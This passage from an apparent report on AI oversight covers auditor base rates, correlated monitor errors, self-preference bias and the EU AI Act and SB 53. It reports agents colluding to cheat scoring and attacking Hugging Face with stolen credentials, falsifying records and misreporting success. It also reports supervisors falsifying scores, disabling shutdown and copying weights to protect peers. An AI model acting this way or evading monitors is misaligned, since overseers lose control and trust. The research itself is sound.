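An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate hardly matters when one transcript in ten is bad, but when one in a thousand is bad, it more than doubles the estimate or pushes it below zero. This is because almost all flags are then false alarms, and the estimate depends on the few that remain after those are subtracted. An error in the detection rate does much less harm. If the auditor caught 80% of bad transcripts but the company believed it caught 70%, the company would estimate that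 0.12% of transcripts were bad instead of 0.1%.

Existing test collections are far too small to measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough. A rate of 5% measured on METR's 1,014 reviewed harmless transcripts has a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way, so the company's estimate could fall anywhere from zero to about 1.8% when the true rate is 0.1%. To reduce the margin to a tenth of a point, people would have to confirm that more than 180,000 transcripts were harmless. Even then, the measured false-alarm rate would apply only to similar work. An auditor tested on programming puzzles may well flag a larger or smaller share of a customer's ordinary sessions.

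*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and evaded monitoring in around 2%. One agent deleted a test that it could not get to work, then reported that it had converted the set. A rate of 2% is about 170 sessions, while an auditor with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag more than 400 harmless ones. Counting every flag would therefore greatly exaggerate the problem, and subtracting the false alarms would give a rough figure at best.

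A better method is to have people read a random sample of the flagged transcripts. Suppose the invented company checks 1,000 of its 50,750 flagged transcripts and finds that 16, or 1.6%, are bad. Since the auditor flags 5.075% of all transcripts, the bad ones it catches make up about 0.08% of the total. Dividing by the 80% detection rate gives an estimate that 0.1% of all transcripts are bad, and the company doesn't need to know its false-alarm rate to calculate this. The sample could easily have contained 8 or 24 bad transcripts by chance, which would put the estimate at 0.05% or 0.15%, but that is accurate enough for many decisions and takes about 170 hours of reading. Without the auditor, reading 1,000 random transcripts would turn up one bad one on average, too few to estimate the rate with any accuracy.

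This supports Hall and Thompson's view, provided that people check a sample. The method still depends on the detection rate, which nobody can measure well for behaviour that agents hide. If the auditor catches only 40% of bad transcripts, half the rate the company assumed, because real cases are subtler than the ones researchers manufactured, the company will report half of the true figure. Comparisons over time are safer. If the auditor and its error rates stay the same, a rising flag rate indicates rising misbehaviour, even when nobody knows the exact level.

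Those error rates may change, however. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, model agents that understand how they are audited and can hide what they do. In their model, stronger auditing makes the remaining violations better hidden. If a company strengthens its auditing and sees fewer flags, the cause could be better behaviour, better concealment or both.

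Gans and Holden also suggest using auditors to deter misconduct, which requires neither catching every case nor counting cases. Random audits can do this even when rare, if the penalty is large enough, the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, and agents cannot learn in advance which work will be audited. The base-rate problem makes large penalties hard to justify, though. If every flag in the invented company automatically led to a penalty, about 98% of penalties would fall on harmless work, so someone would have to confirm the flags first.

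### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test began to communicate and work together to cheat the test's scoring, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises studying what the agents had done and why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had to work through about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

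The researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed trees of further agents. The agents searched for patterns and picked out a few passages for people to read. The work used roughly $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers tried to check it by hand, but the reports were long, hard to follow and often did not highlight the most important findings, so they had to defer substantially to the agents.

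The main difficulty here was working out what each agent had done and how to describe it. Base rates were less of a problem because OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that used the message board, so misbehaviour was common in them. Even simple counts depended on the criteria the analysis agents used. One search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had found around 50%.

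Another search found 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which agents had successfully falsified parts of the record. The researchers know this search missed several cases, including one by the agent that started the message board, so they expect the true share to be somewhat higher. An auditor's miss rate normally measures how well it reads the evidence, but here some of the evidence was itself false. However, all the falsification the researchers found was small in scale and easy to recognise.

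The researchers state three limitations of relying on machine analysis. The most ordinary is that the agents may have made errors that nobody caught. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The researchers also worry that the analysis agents' biases influenced their own impressions. GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had another analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first account might have overstated the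 concern, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

An analysis agent can find the right transcript and report nothing false, yet still leave its reader with the wrong idea of what happened. A scoring test like METR's would not necessarily reveal this, because false-alarm and miss rates don't measure it. A person who reads only the summary is also unlikely to notice.

The remaining limitation is that the analysis agents might have been deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was used for the analysis, was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, so its independence is in question as well as its accuracy. The researchers did not notice it lying, but they are not confident that they would have.

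The researchers could check some of their findings without trusting the agents much. To see whether important transcripts were missing, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded from the results that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the activity on the message board. They also tested their method for reconstructing the times of events against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. Such checks work because the questions have definite answers. To judge whether an account of an agent's motives was too charitable, the researchers had to rely on reading what they could.

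METR judges that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written more useful reports. It also judges that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. Simple arithmetic supports the second judgment. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, they would contain around a billion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them.

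## Whether a machine supervisor is independent of what it supervises

In METR's investigation, the analysis agents ran on the same model as some of the agents they were investigating. A supervisor can lack independence in several ways, and each needs a different remedy. It may share the blind spots of the system it checks, so that both get the same case wrong. It may favour its own work or work that resembles it. It may also collude with the other system, protecting it from the people in charge.

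### Shared blind spots

Suppose two monitors check the same work, and each misses a share m of the bad cases. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same case with probability m². If their misses have a correlation r, the probability is:

m² + r·m(1 − m)

The correlation r is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both monitors miss exactly the same cases. The second term, the extra overlap, can be at most m(1 − m), since two monitors can't both miss more cases than either misses alone, and r is the share of this maximum that occurs.

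| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 0.26% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

If two monitors each miss 10% of cases, the second catches nine-tenths of the first's misses when their misses are independent, but less than half when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Correlation increases joint misses by a larger factor when the monitors are more accurate. At a 1% miss rate, a correlation of 0.5 makes joint misses about 50 times as common as they would be if the misses were independent. In general, if both monitors have miss rate m and their misses have correlation r, the chance that one misses a case the other has missed is m + r(1 − m), which is never below r.

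Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how often different models make the same mistake. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger dataset of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

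These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas r depends on how often they are wrong together. The comparison with random guessing slightly exaggerates how alike the models are, because exam questions often include a tempting wrong answer that unrelated models would choose too. But tempting answers do not explain why some pairs agree more than others. In the larger dataset, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

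Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. This matters because two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Their measure divides the agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce by the largest possible excess. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in more capable groups made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this.

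Both studies used exam questions and models from early 2025 or before, so the exact figures may not hold for current models that read agents' transcripts. But if the trend has continued, a company that replaces both its agent and its monitor with better models may get fewer errors overall but a larger share that neither model notices.

### Why a panel of judges adds less than it seems to

A company could add more supervisors and let them vote. The case for doing so goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Each of M voters has to decide between two answers and is right with probability p, independently of the others. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which applies the theorem to AI classifiers, gives the probability that the majority is right as:

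Σ C(M, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(M − k)

The sum runs over every number of correct votes k that makes a majority, and C(M, k) counts the ways of choosing which k voters are right. If p is above one half, the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the panel grows. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time, and nine produce one 98% of the time. If p is below one half, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge. Nine judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority 27% of the time.

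The theorem fails in practice mostly because cases differ in difficulty. Suppose each judge is right 85% of the time on nine-tenths of cases and 35% of the time on the remaining tenth, which someone has disguised well. Each judge's overall accuracy is still 80%. As the panel grows, the majority becomes almost always right on the ordinary cases and almost always wrong on the disguised ones, so its accuracy approaches 90% instead of 100%. The disguised cases may be the ones that matter most to a supervisor. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) includes a warning that correlated errors can reduce or even reverse the advantage of a majority.

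A standard formula converts a panel of N correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives it as:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged 1,000 items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. At that correlation, the nine were worth an estimated 2.18 independent judges, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. In about half of these shared errors, the judges reported a contradiction that wasn't there.

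The correlation varied from 0.16 to 0.60 between pairs of judges, so it matters which judges a company picks. If the same correlations held for monitors that each miss 10% of bad cases, 2.4% of bad cases would get past both monitors in the least correlated pair, and 6.4% would get past both in the most correlated pair.

### Favouritism toward similar work

A judge that shares a model's mistakes will seem to favour that model. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model from Alibaba, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more capable Meta model's. Across all nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher marks than their accuracy justified.

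This result could arise even if judges had no preference for models like themselves. A judge without an answer key compares each answer with its own, so it marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves. They also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers differed.

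A model that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) rules out this explanation by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order and without names. If a model placed its own answer second and the other seven placed that answer fourth on average, its bias was two places.

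All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight, including models whose answers the others ranked among the weakest. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large. Giving the judges a scoring guide did not remove it. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced it by only about a tenth of a place, so hiding the names does not prevent it. A model may recognise its own style, or it may make the same error about a drug when it judges as when it answers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but a hospital that used such rankings to choose a model would be misled either way.

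The bias can also depend on how a developer sets up the check. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models on rating the correctness or risk of actions. They often rated the same action more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented it for review. The effect was strongest for actions a model had just produced, and much weaker or absent for actions by other models or by people. An agent that reviews its own work at the end of a session is therefore a poor supervisor, and a developer who tests it on other agents' records would miss this bias. Starting a fresh conversation for the review is an easy improvement, though Ansari and colleagues' judges favoured their own answers even when the answers did not come from the same conversation.

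### Collusion and protection

In the best-known experiments with machine supervisors, the supervisor protected another system without any request from it, which is more one-sided than ordinary collusion. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, made eight leading models each responsible for another AI agent. In one task, the supervising model scored 20 of the agent's answers, which were bad enough to fail. A failing score meant the agent would be shut down. The supervisor also learned that the two had worked together before.

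All eight models sometimes protected the agent they were supervising, though nobody had told them to. They introduced errors into their reports, disabled the shutdown setting or copied the agent's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. The rate of this behavior reached 99% at its highest and was higher for agents with a record of cooperation. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some supervisors graded accurately when they thought people were watching but otherwise altered the scores.

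*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. Its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low score, and the four models in this test protected the person about as much as they had protected the agent. This is evidence against a special loyalty among machines. A general reluctance to harm whoever depends on the score would also explain the results, and so might imitation of how people behave in stories about colleagues. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), the researcher Peter Wallich is quoted as thinking it more robust to say that "models are just doing weird things." Whatever its cause, the behavior is a problem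 for companies that rely on the scores.

Some models treat their own family differently. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how far five models acted as if other models' welfare mattered. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models from their own family, while the other three did not.

A supervisor may also give a false verdict to protect the behaviour it is judging. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an agent in a transcript had followed its operator's instructions. The right answer was no in all 18 transcripts, because the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had refused on ethical grounds to help with surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. The researchers told the models that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train this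 behaviour out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts, and Opus 4.8 in 74.4%.

Those rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3% when the prompt instead said that the "compliant" label would count against the behaviour. The transcripts and the correct answer had not changed, so the stated consequence of the label must have caused most of the errors. Judges from four other developers gave wrong labels in 1.1% to 14.4% of attempts. The comparison with these judges is less informative because Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, and other models might mislabel transcripts about something else.

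A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels to 6.7%, but the model then gave no usable label in about three-quarters of attempts, mostly because it declined to. Declining is far better than giving a false answer, since people can see it and take over the case. But when Lynch and colleagues offered "decline to label" as an official answer under the original definition, the Claude judges still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of attempts. Many of these judges had understood the transcript, so testing whether they could recognise refusals would not have revealed the problem.

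Evidence of agents coordinating with each other also comes from outside experiments on supervision. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face justified continuing on the grounds that their peers were doing it. Instances of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across safety tests that were meant to be separate. None of these agents was supervising the others, so the incidents show that unplanned cooperation is possible but not that a monitor would join in.

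Agents built on the same model do not always cooperate. Anderson recounts an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents had to convert the same code into different programming languages. The agents often tried to shut each other down, and some resorted to self-replicating malware. Their assigned goals evidently mattered more than the model they shared. A developer may therefore be able to make a monitor oppose an agent built on the same model, but the two would still share blind spots.

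### The regress of supervisors

One objection is that any supervisor that can make mistakes or take sides needs its own supervisor, which can fail as well. Either the chain never ends, or it ends with something that everyone trusts without checking. On this view, if an unchecked supervisor is acceptable at the end of the chain, there is no clear reason to supervise the agent in the first place.

The argument treats trust as all or nothing. Three supervisors that each independently miss 10% of bad cases together miss only 0.1%, and a company may reasonably decide that a fourth isn't worth the money. This answer is weaker when supervisors share blind spots. The panel of nine judges was unanimously wrong on 5.1% of the items, and a tenth model of the same kind would probably have got most of those wrong too. Adding similar supervisors stops helping once the only errors left are the ones they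 all make.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the regress in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* Hurwicz had helped to found mechanism design, which studies rules that work even when the people subject to them pursue their own interests. Such rules need enforcers, who have interests of their own. One solution is to have the guardians check each other, so that none goes unchecked. This works only if each has a reason to report the others, which two guards lack if both take bribes and both would lose if either talked.

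Jean Tirole analysed the danger of collusion between supervisors and the workers they supervise in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, a principal hires a supervisor to find out how productive a worker is. The supervisor sometimes finds proof, which they can hide but not forge. A productive worker who appears unproductive gets the same pay for less effort, and so is willing to pay the supervisor to keep quiet. If silence is worth $100 to the worker, the principal has to offer the supervisor at least $100 for the proof. This prevents collusion, but it makes supervision more expensive and therefore less useful.

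Machine supervisors fit this model only partly. Potter and colleagues' supervisors protected the other agent without receiving anything, so there was no bribe for a principal to outbid. The corresponding measure would be to reward accurate reports in training strongly enough to outweigh other influences on the verdict, which requires cases where the trainers already know the right answer. A more practical measure, based on Tirole's assumption about evidence, would be to require the supervisor to cite the passage behind its verdict. Mythos Preview could return a false label, but the transcript still showed the refusal. The principal could check the cited passage, though the supervisor could still leave out passages that contradict its verdict.

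Another reply is that each check can be simpler than the work it checks. In the benefits office, an agent might need a hundred steps to settle a claim, a monitor could read those steps, and a ten-line program could confirm that no payment exceeded the cap. Someone has to check the program too, but one careful reading may be enough, so the chain ends with something people can inspect. But the program enforces only the cap, and a payment below it can still go to the wrong person. Where the final check relies on a model's opinion, Goel and colleagues warn that a style similar to its own may influence the verdict, even if checking is easier than doing the work.

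The chain can also end with people, who set the standard and have the authority to switch the machines off. They too can be wrong or dishonest, but their errors usually have different causes from a machine's, so they are useful as a final check even when they are not especially accurate.

### Mutual checking in teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that check each other can do without an outside supervisor. The researchers asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between patients' safety and cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one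 manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, and ran each version about 30 times.

With Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Srinivasan and colleagues then required a reviewer to approve every piece of work. They tried dedicated reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and review by the manager, and repeated all three with reviewers instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. None reliably closed the gap.

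Appointing one programmer as safety lead helped much more. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. The table gives the average gain over the ordinary team across all five models. The last column shows the gain remaining after adjusting statistically for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it.

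| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught | Gain left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears in the last column. Agents in a team tended to finish their own part and leave the rest alone, even when they saw the whole was failing. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The lead seems to help by giving one agent the job the others were leaving undone. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, hardly affected testing or repair and probably made each programmer more cautious.

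The combination was the most reliable arrangement, because the lead alone gave uneven results with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. The combination also worked best when teams built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, although it left a gap of 8 points with Opus 4.6. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference there. A Claude model searched the transcripts for these behaviours, so favouritism could have affected the explanation. It could not have affected the number of sepsis cases caught, which came from records with known outcomes.

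This case only partly undermines Hurwicz's circle, because his guardians need a reason to expose each other, and these reviewers gained nothing by finding fault and mostly judged one piece at a time. The reviewers ran on the same model as the programmers, but so did the safety lead, which succeeded. In this case, the reviewers' failure therefore had less to do with shared blind spots than with their lack of responsibility for the whole program and of the power to act on it. The lead is still a single agent that nobody in the team supervises, and the researchers knew it had done well only because they could run the finished program on patients whose outcomes they knew.

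### What makes supervisors more independent

Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agent, ideally from a different family, which is less common. The evidence suggests that this helps more against favouritism than against shared blind spots. In Lynch and colleagues' experiment, other developers' models were much less likely to protect Claude's refusals. But in Kim and colleagues' larger dataset, agreement on wrong answers was around 40% even for models from different companies. Models sold by different companies may not even be very different. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection. Companies should therefore measure the overlap in errors before choosing a monitor. They also have to decide whether to let a competitor's model read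 their agents' records.

*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes removing model names from everything a machine supervisor reads. This might reduce the protection that Potter and colleagues found, which depended on the supervisor having information about its relationship with the agent. It would do little about a model's preference for its own answers, which Ansari and colleagues observed even without model names.

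Giving supervisors different evidence can also help, even when they run on the same model. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* had one model classify speakers in recordings of city council meetings three times, with different examples or context each time. The three versions were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right 94.3% of the time, so varying the inputs produced only a small part of the possible gain. Monitors that examine different kinds of evidence may do better. For example, if one monitor reads an agent's explanation and another inspects the resulting files, a misleading explanation can fool only the first.

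People can check a random sample of what the machines have passed. Neither the agent nor its supervisor can know in advance which records a person will read, which matters if some supervisors grade honestly only when they expect to be watched. But random checks find few rare failures. If the invented company from the false-alarm calculations, with 1,000 bad transcripts in a million, used two auditors that each missed 10% of the bad ones, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, about 55 bad transcripts would get past both. Someone who read 1,000 of the passed transcripts at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding one. If a tenth of all transcripts were bad, the same number of checks would find about six.

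Planting known failures makes better use of people's time when bad cases are rare. Suppose the company slips 200 bad transcripts into the work of two auditors that each miss 10% of bad cases. About two transcripts would get past both auditors if their errors were independent, and about eleven would if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The number of shared misses therefore measures independence directly, whether the overlap comes from blind spots, favouritism or collusion. People have to write or at least confirm the planted cases, because a model that invents them may leave out failures that both it and the auditors fail to detect. People also have blind spots, and in Anthropic's study of planted commands they did worst on the commands the classifier had missed.

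## Who answers for oversight carried out by machines

Some bad cases will get past all of an organisation's supervisors, however many it uses, and someone then has to answer for the harm. Suppose the payment agent in the benefits office misreads a self-employed claimant's accounts and stops the family's housing benefit. The monitor passes the decision, the clerk never sees it, and the family loses its flat. The blame could fall on the company that developed the agent, the city that deployed it, the company that made the monitor, or the clerk the city named as overseer.

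Who is to blame depends largely on why the monitor missed the case. If its maker tested it only on employees' wage slips but sold it for every kind of claim, the maker bears much of the blame. If the maker disclosed the weakness and the city ignored it, or if the city raised the alert threshold to save staff time, the fault is largely the city's. The agent's developer still made the original error and can't excuse it by saying someone else should have caught it.

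The monitor may also have worked as specified, since a single miss doesn't show that it was defective. But somebody decided that its miss rate, say 5%, was good enough for decisions about people's homes. In such cases the person to ask is whoever accepted that rate, and their evidence for it matters more than the individual miss.

Liability law only partly reflects this reasoning. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and allows claims against the maker of a defective component. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would probably do little for a family that lost a benefit payment. The family would have to appeal against the city, which remains the legal decision-maker even if it uses machines to reach its decisions.

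### The moral crumple zone

The clerk may still get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person is held responsible for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

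An operator who takes blame that belongs partly to others can still be at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators had criticised the company's safety culture and its poor supervision of its drivers.

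The clerk nominally oversees the monitor, which handles 2,000 claims a month, holding 100 for the clerk to review and passing the other 1,900. It is fair to blame the clerk for releasing a plainly wrong payment among the 100, provided the clerk had the full file and enough time. For the other 1,900, the clerk had no alert and no reason to look. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take about 317 hours, or roughly two months' work every month. A job description that makes the clerk "responsible for the accuracy of all payments" therefore puts the clerk in a crumple zone for 95% of them.

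The city could fix this by making the clerk answerable for the held claims and a monthly sample of the rest, and making a manager answerable for the alert threshold and the sample size. The manager would need the authority and budget to change both.

AI companies may have the opposite problem, in which a power exists but outsiders cannot tell who holds it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. They applied safety methods from aviation and nuclear power to a generic AI developer modelled on public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They found no public record of who can pause or restrict a model. One named role can approve a model's temporary use before an audit ends, but nobody is publicly named as able to withdraw that approval.

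According to the same article, a model reviews about 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, around 30 minutes after it occurs, while people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week. By the time of review, the agent's code may already be part of the product. If the company blamed a failure on whoever read that week's summaries, Elish's term would fit. However, the analysis relies on public descriptions, and the companies may have assigned these powers privately.

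### Article 14, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act classifies software that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits as high-risk, so Article 14 would cover the payment agent. The article uses the term "natural persons", which in law means human beings as opposed to companies and other bodies.

| Clause | What it requires | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider designs the system so that natural persons can effectively oversee it while it is in use | The agent's developer gives the city a workable means of supervision |
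| 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse | The city looks for wrongful refusals as well as overpayments |
| 3 | Measures match the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. The provider builds them in, specifies them for the deployer, or both | An agent that settles claims itself needs more supervision than a calculator |
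| 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits and detect anomalies | The clerk knows that the agent struggles with self-employed income |
| 4(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | The clerk learns how easily people accept the agent's figures |
| 4(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | The clerk can tell an estimate from a verified amount |
| 4(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | The clerk can reinstate a payment |
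| 4(e) | Overseers can intervene, or stop the system safely | The clerk can halt the agent without freezing everyone's rent |
| 5 | Before anyone acts on a remote biometric identification, two competent people separately confirm it, with some exceptions for policing and borders | Does not apply |

Clause 4 qualifies its whole list with "as appropriate and proportionate", and its wording on automation bias is weak. It requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but does not require anyone to measure or reduce it. Awareness may not achieve much, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study knew that the automatic checks were incomplete and still missed most of the silent defects.

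Article 26 separately requires the deployer, here the city, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Both articles place their duties on organisations, not on the employee who does the overseeing. This gives the clerk some protection, because a city that names an overseer without the time or power to act would itself be breaking the rule.

None of these obligations applies yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the payment agent. For high-risk AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.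 A grace period may give some systems already on the market longer.

### Whether a machine supervisor could satisfy Article 14

On a strict reading, a monitor could not meet the article's oversight requirement. The article refers to natural persons throughout, and a duty to stay aware of automation bias makes sense only for a human. Article 26 also requires the city to assign oversight to people. A monitor might be a useful tool, but the city would still need someone able to detect the payment agent's errors, and a person who sees only what the monitor flags cannot detect the errors it misses.

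A more permissive reading starts from clause 1, which requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively but not that they examine each decision. Clause 3 allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system, and the Act's recital 73 mentions built-in constraints that the system cannot override. With 2,000 claims a month, a monitor may be the only way for one clerk to detect anomalies. The monitor would do most of the checking, and the clerk would oversee the agent through it.

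Clause 5 supports the permissive reading. It requires two people to individually confirm results for one type of system, which suggests that the legislators spelled out case-by-case human review where they wanted it. But even under this reading, machines can't supervise alone, because a person must still have the authority to override and stop the agent. The monitor's miss rate also becomes a legal matter, because a city that has never sampled the claims its monitor passed would struggle to show that anyone oversees the agent "effectively".

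The monitor may also need an overseer. If it can hold or release benefit payments, it arguably helps decide who receives them, which would make it a high-risk system itself. No court has ruled on this, and none is likely to before the obligations apply.

### California's SB 53 and internal use

An AI company's own coding agents mostly fall outside the Act's list of high-risk uses, although they may work on the systems that train the next model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues called this internal deployment, meaning that a system is available only to the organisation that developed it. They wrote that its governance "appears absent" and recommended that companies create a dedicated board to oversee decisions about internal deployment and a team to do the technical monitoring.

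California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

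Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Unlike Article 14, SB 53 does not require a human overseer. A developer could leave nearly all of its internal supervision to machines, provided it describes the arrangement truthfully and keeps to it. The law also does not require a publicly named person to be responsible for the risk assessments, one of the gaps that the Oxford and SaferAI researchers found. They suggest that companies publish summary indicators and give the full operational data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. The Institute for Law & AI goes further and wants mandatory incident reporting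 backed by a power to investigate.

### Whether a developer can supervise itself

SB 53 leaves the developer in charge of the agent, the monitor, the threshold and the response to an alert. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that such an arrangement isn't governance at all, because governing requires two distinct parties, just as refereeing a football match requires someone other than the teams. Sawaf accepts that an internal system might catch every harmful output, but outsiders would have to rely on the company to verify that it had.

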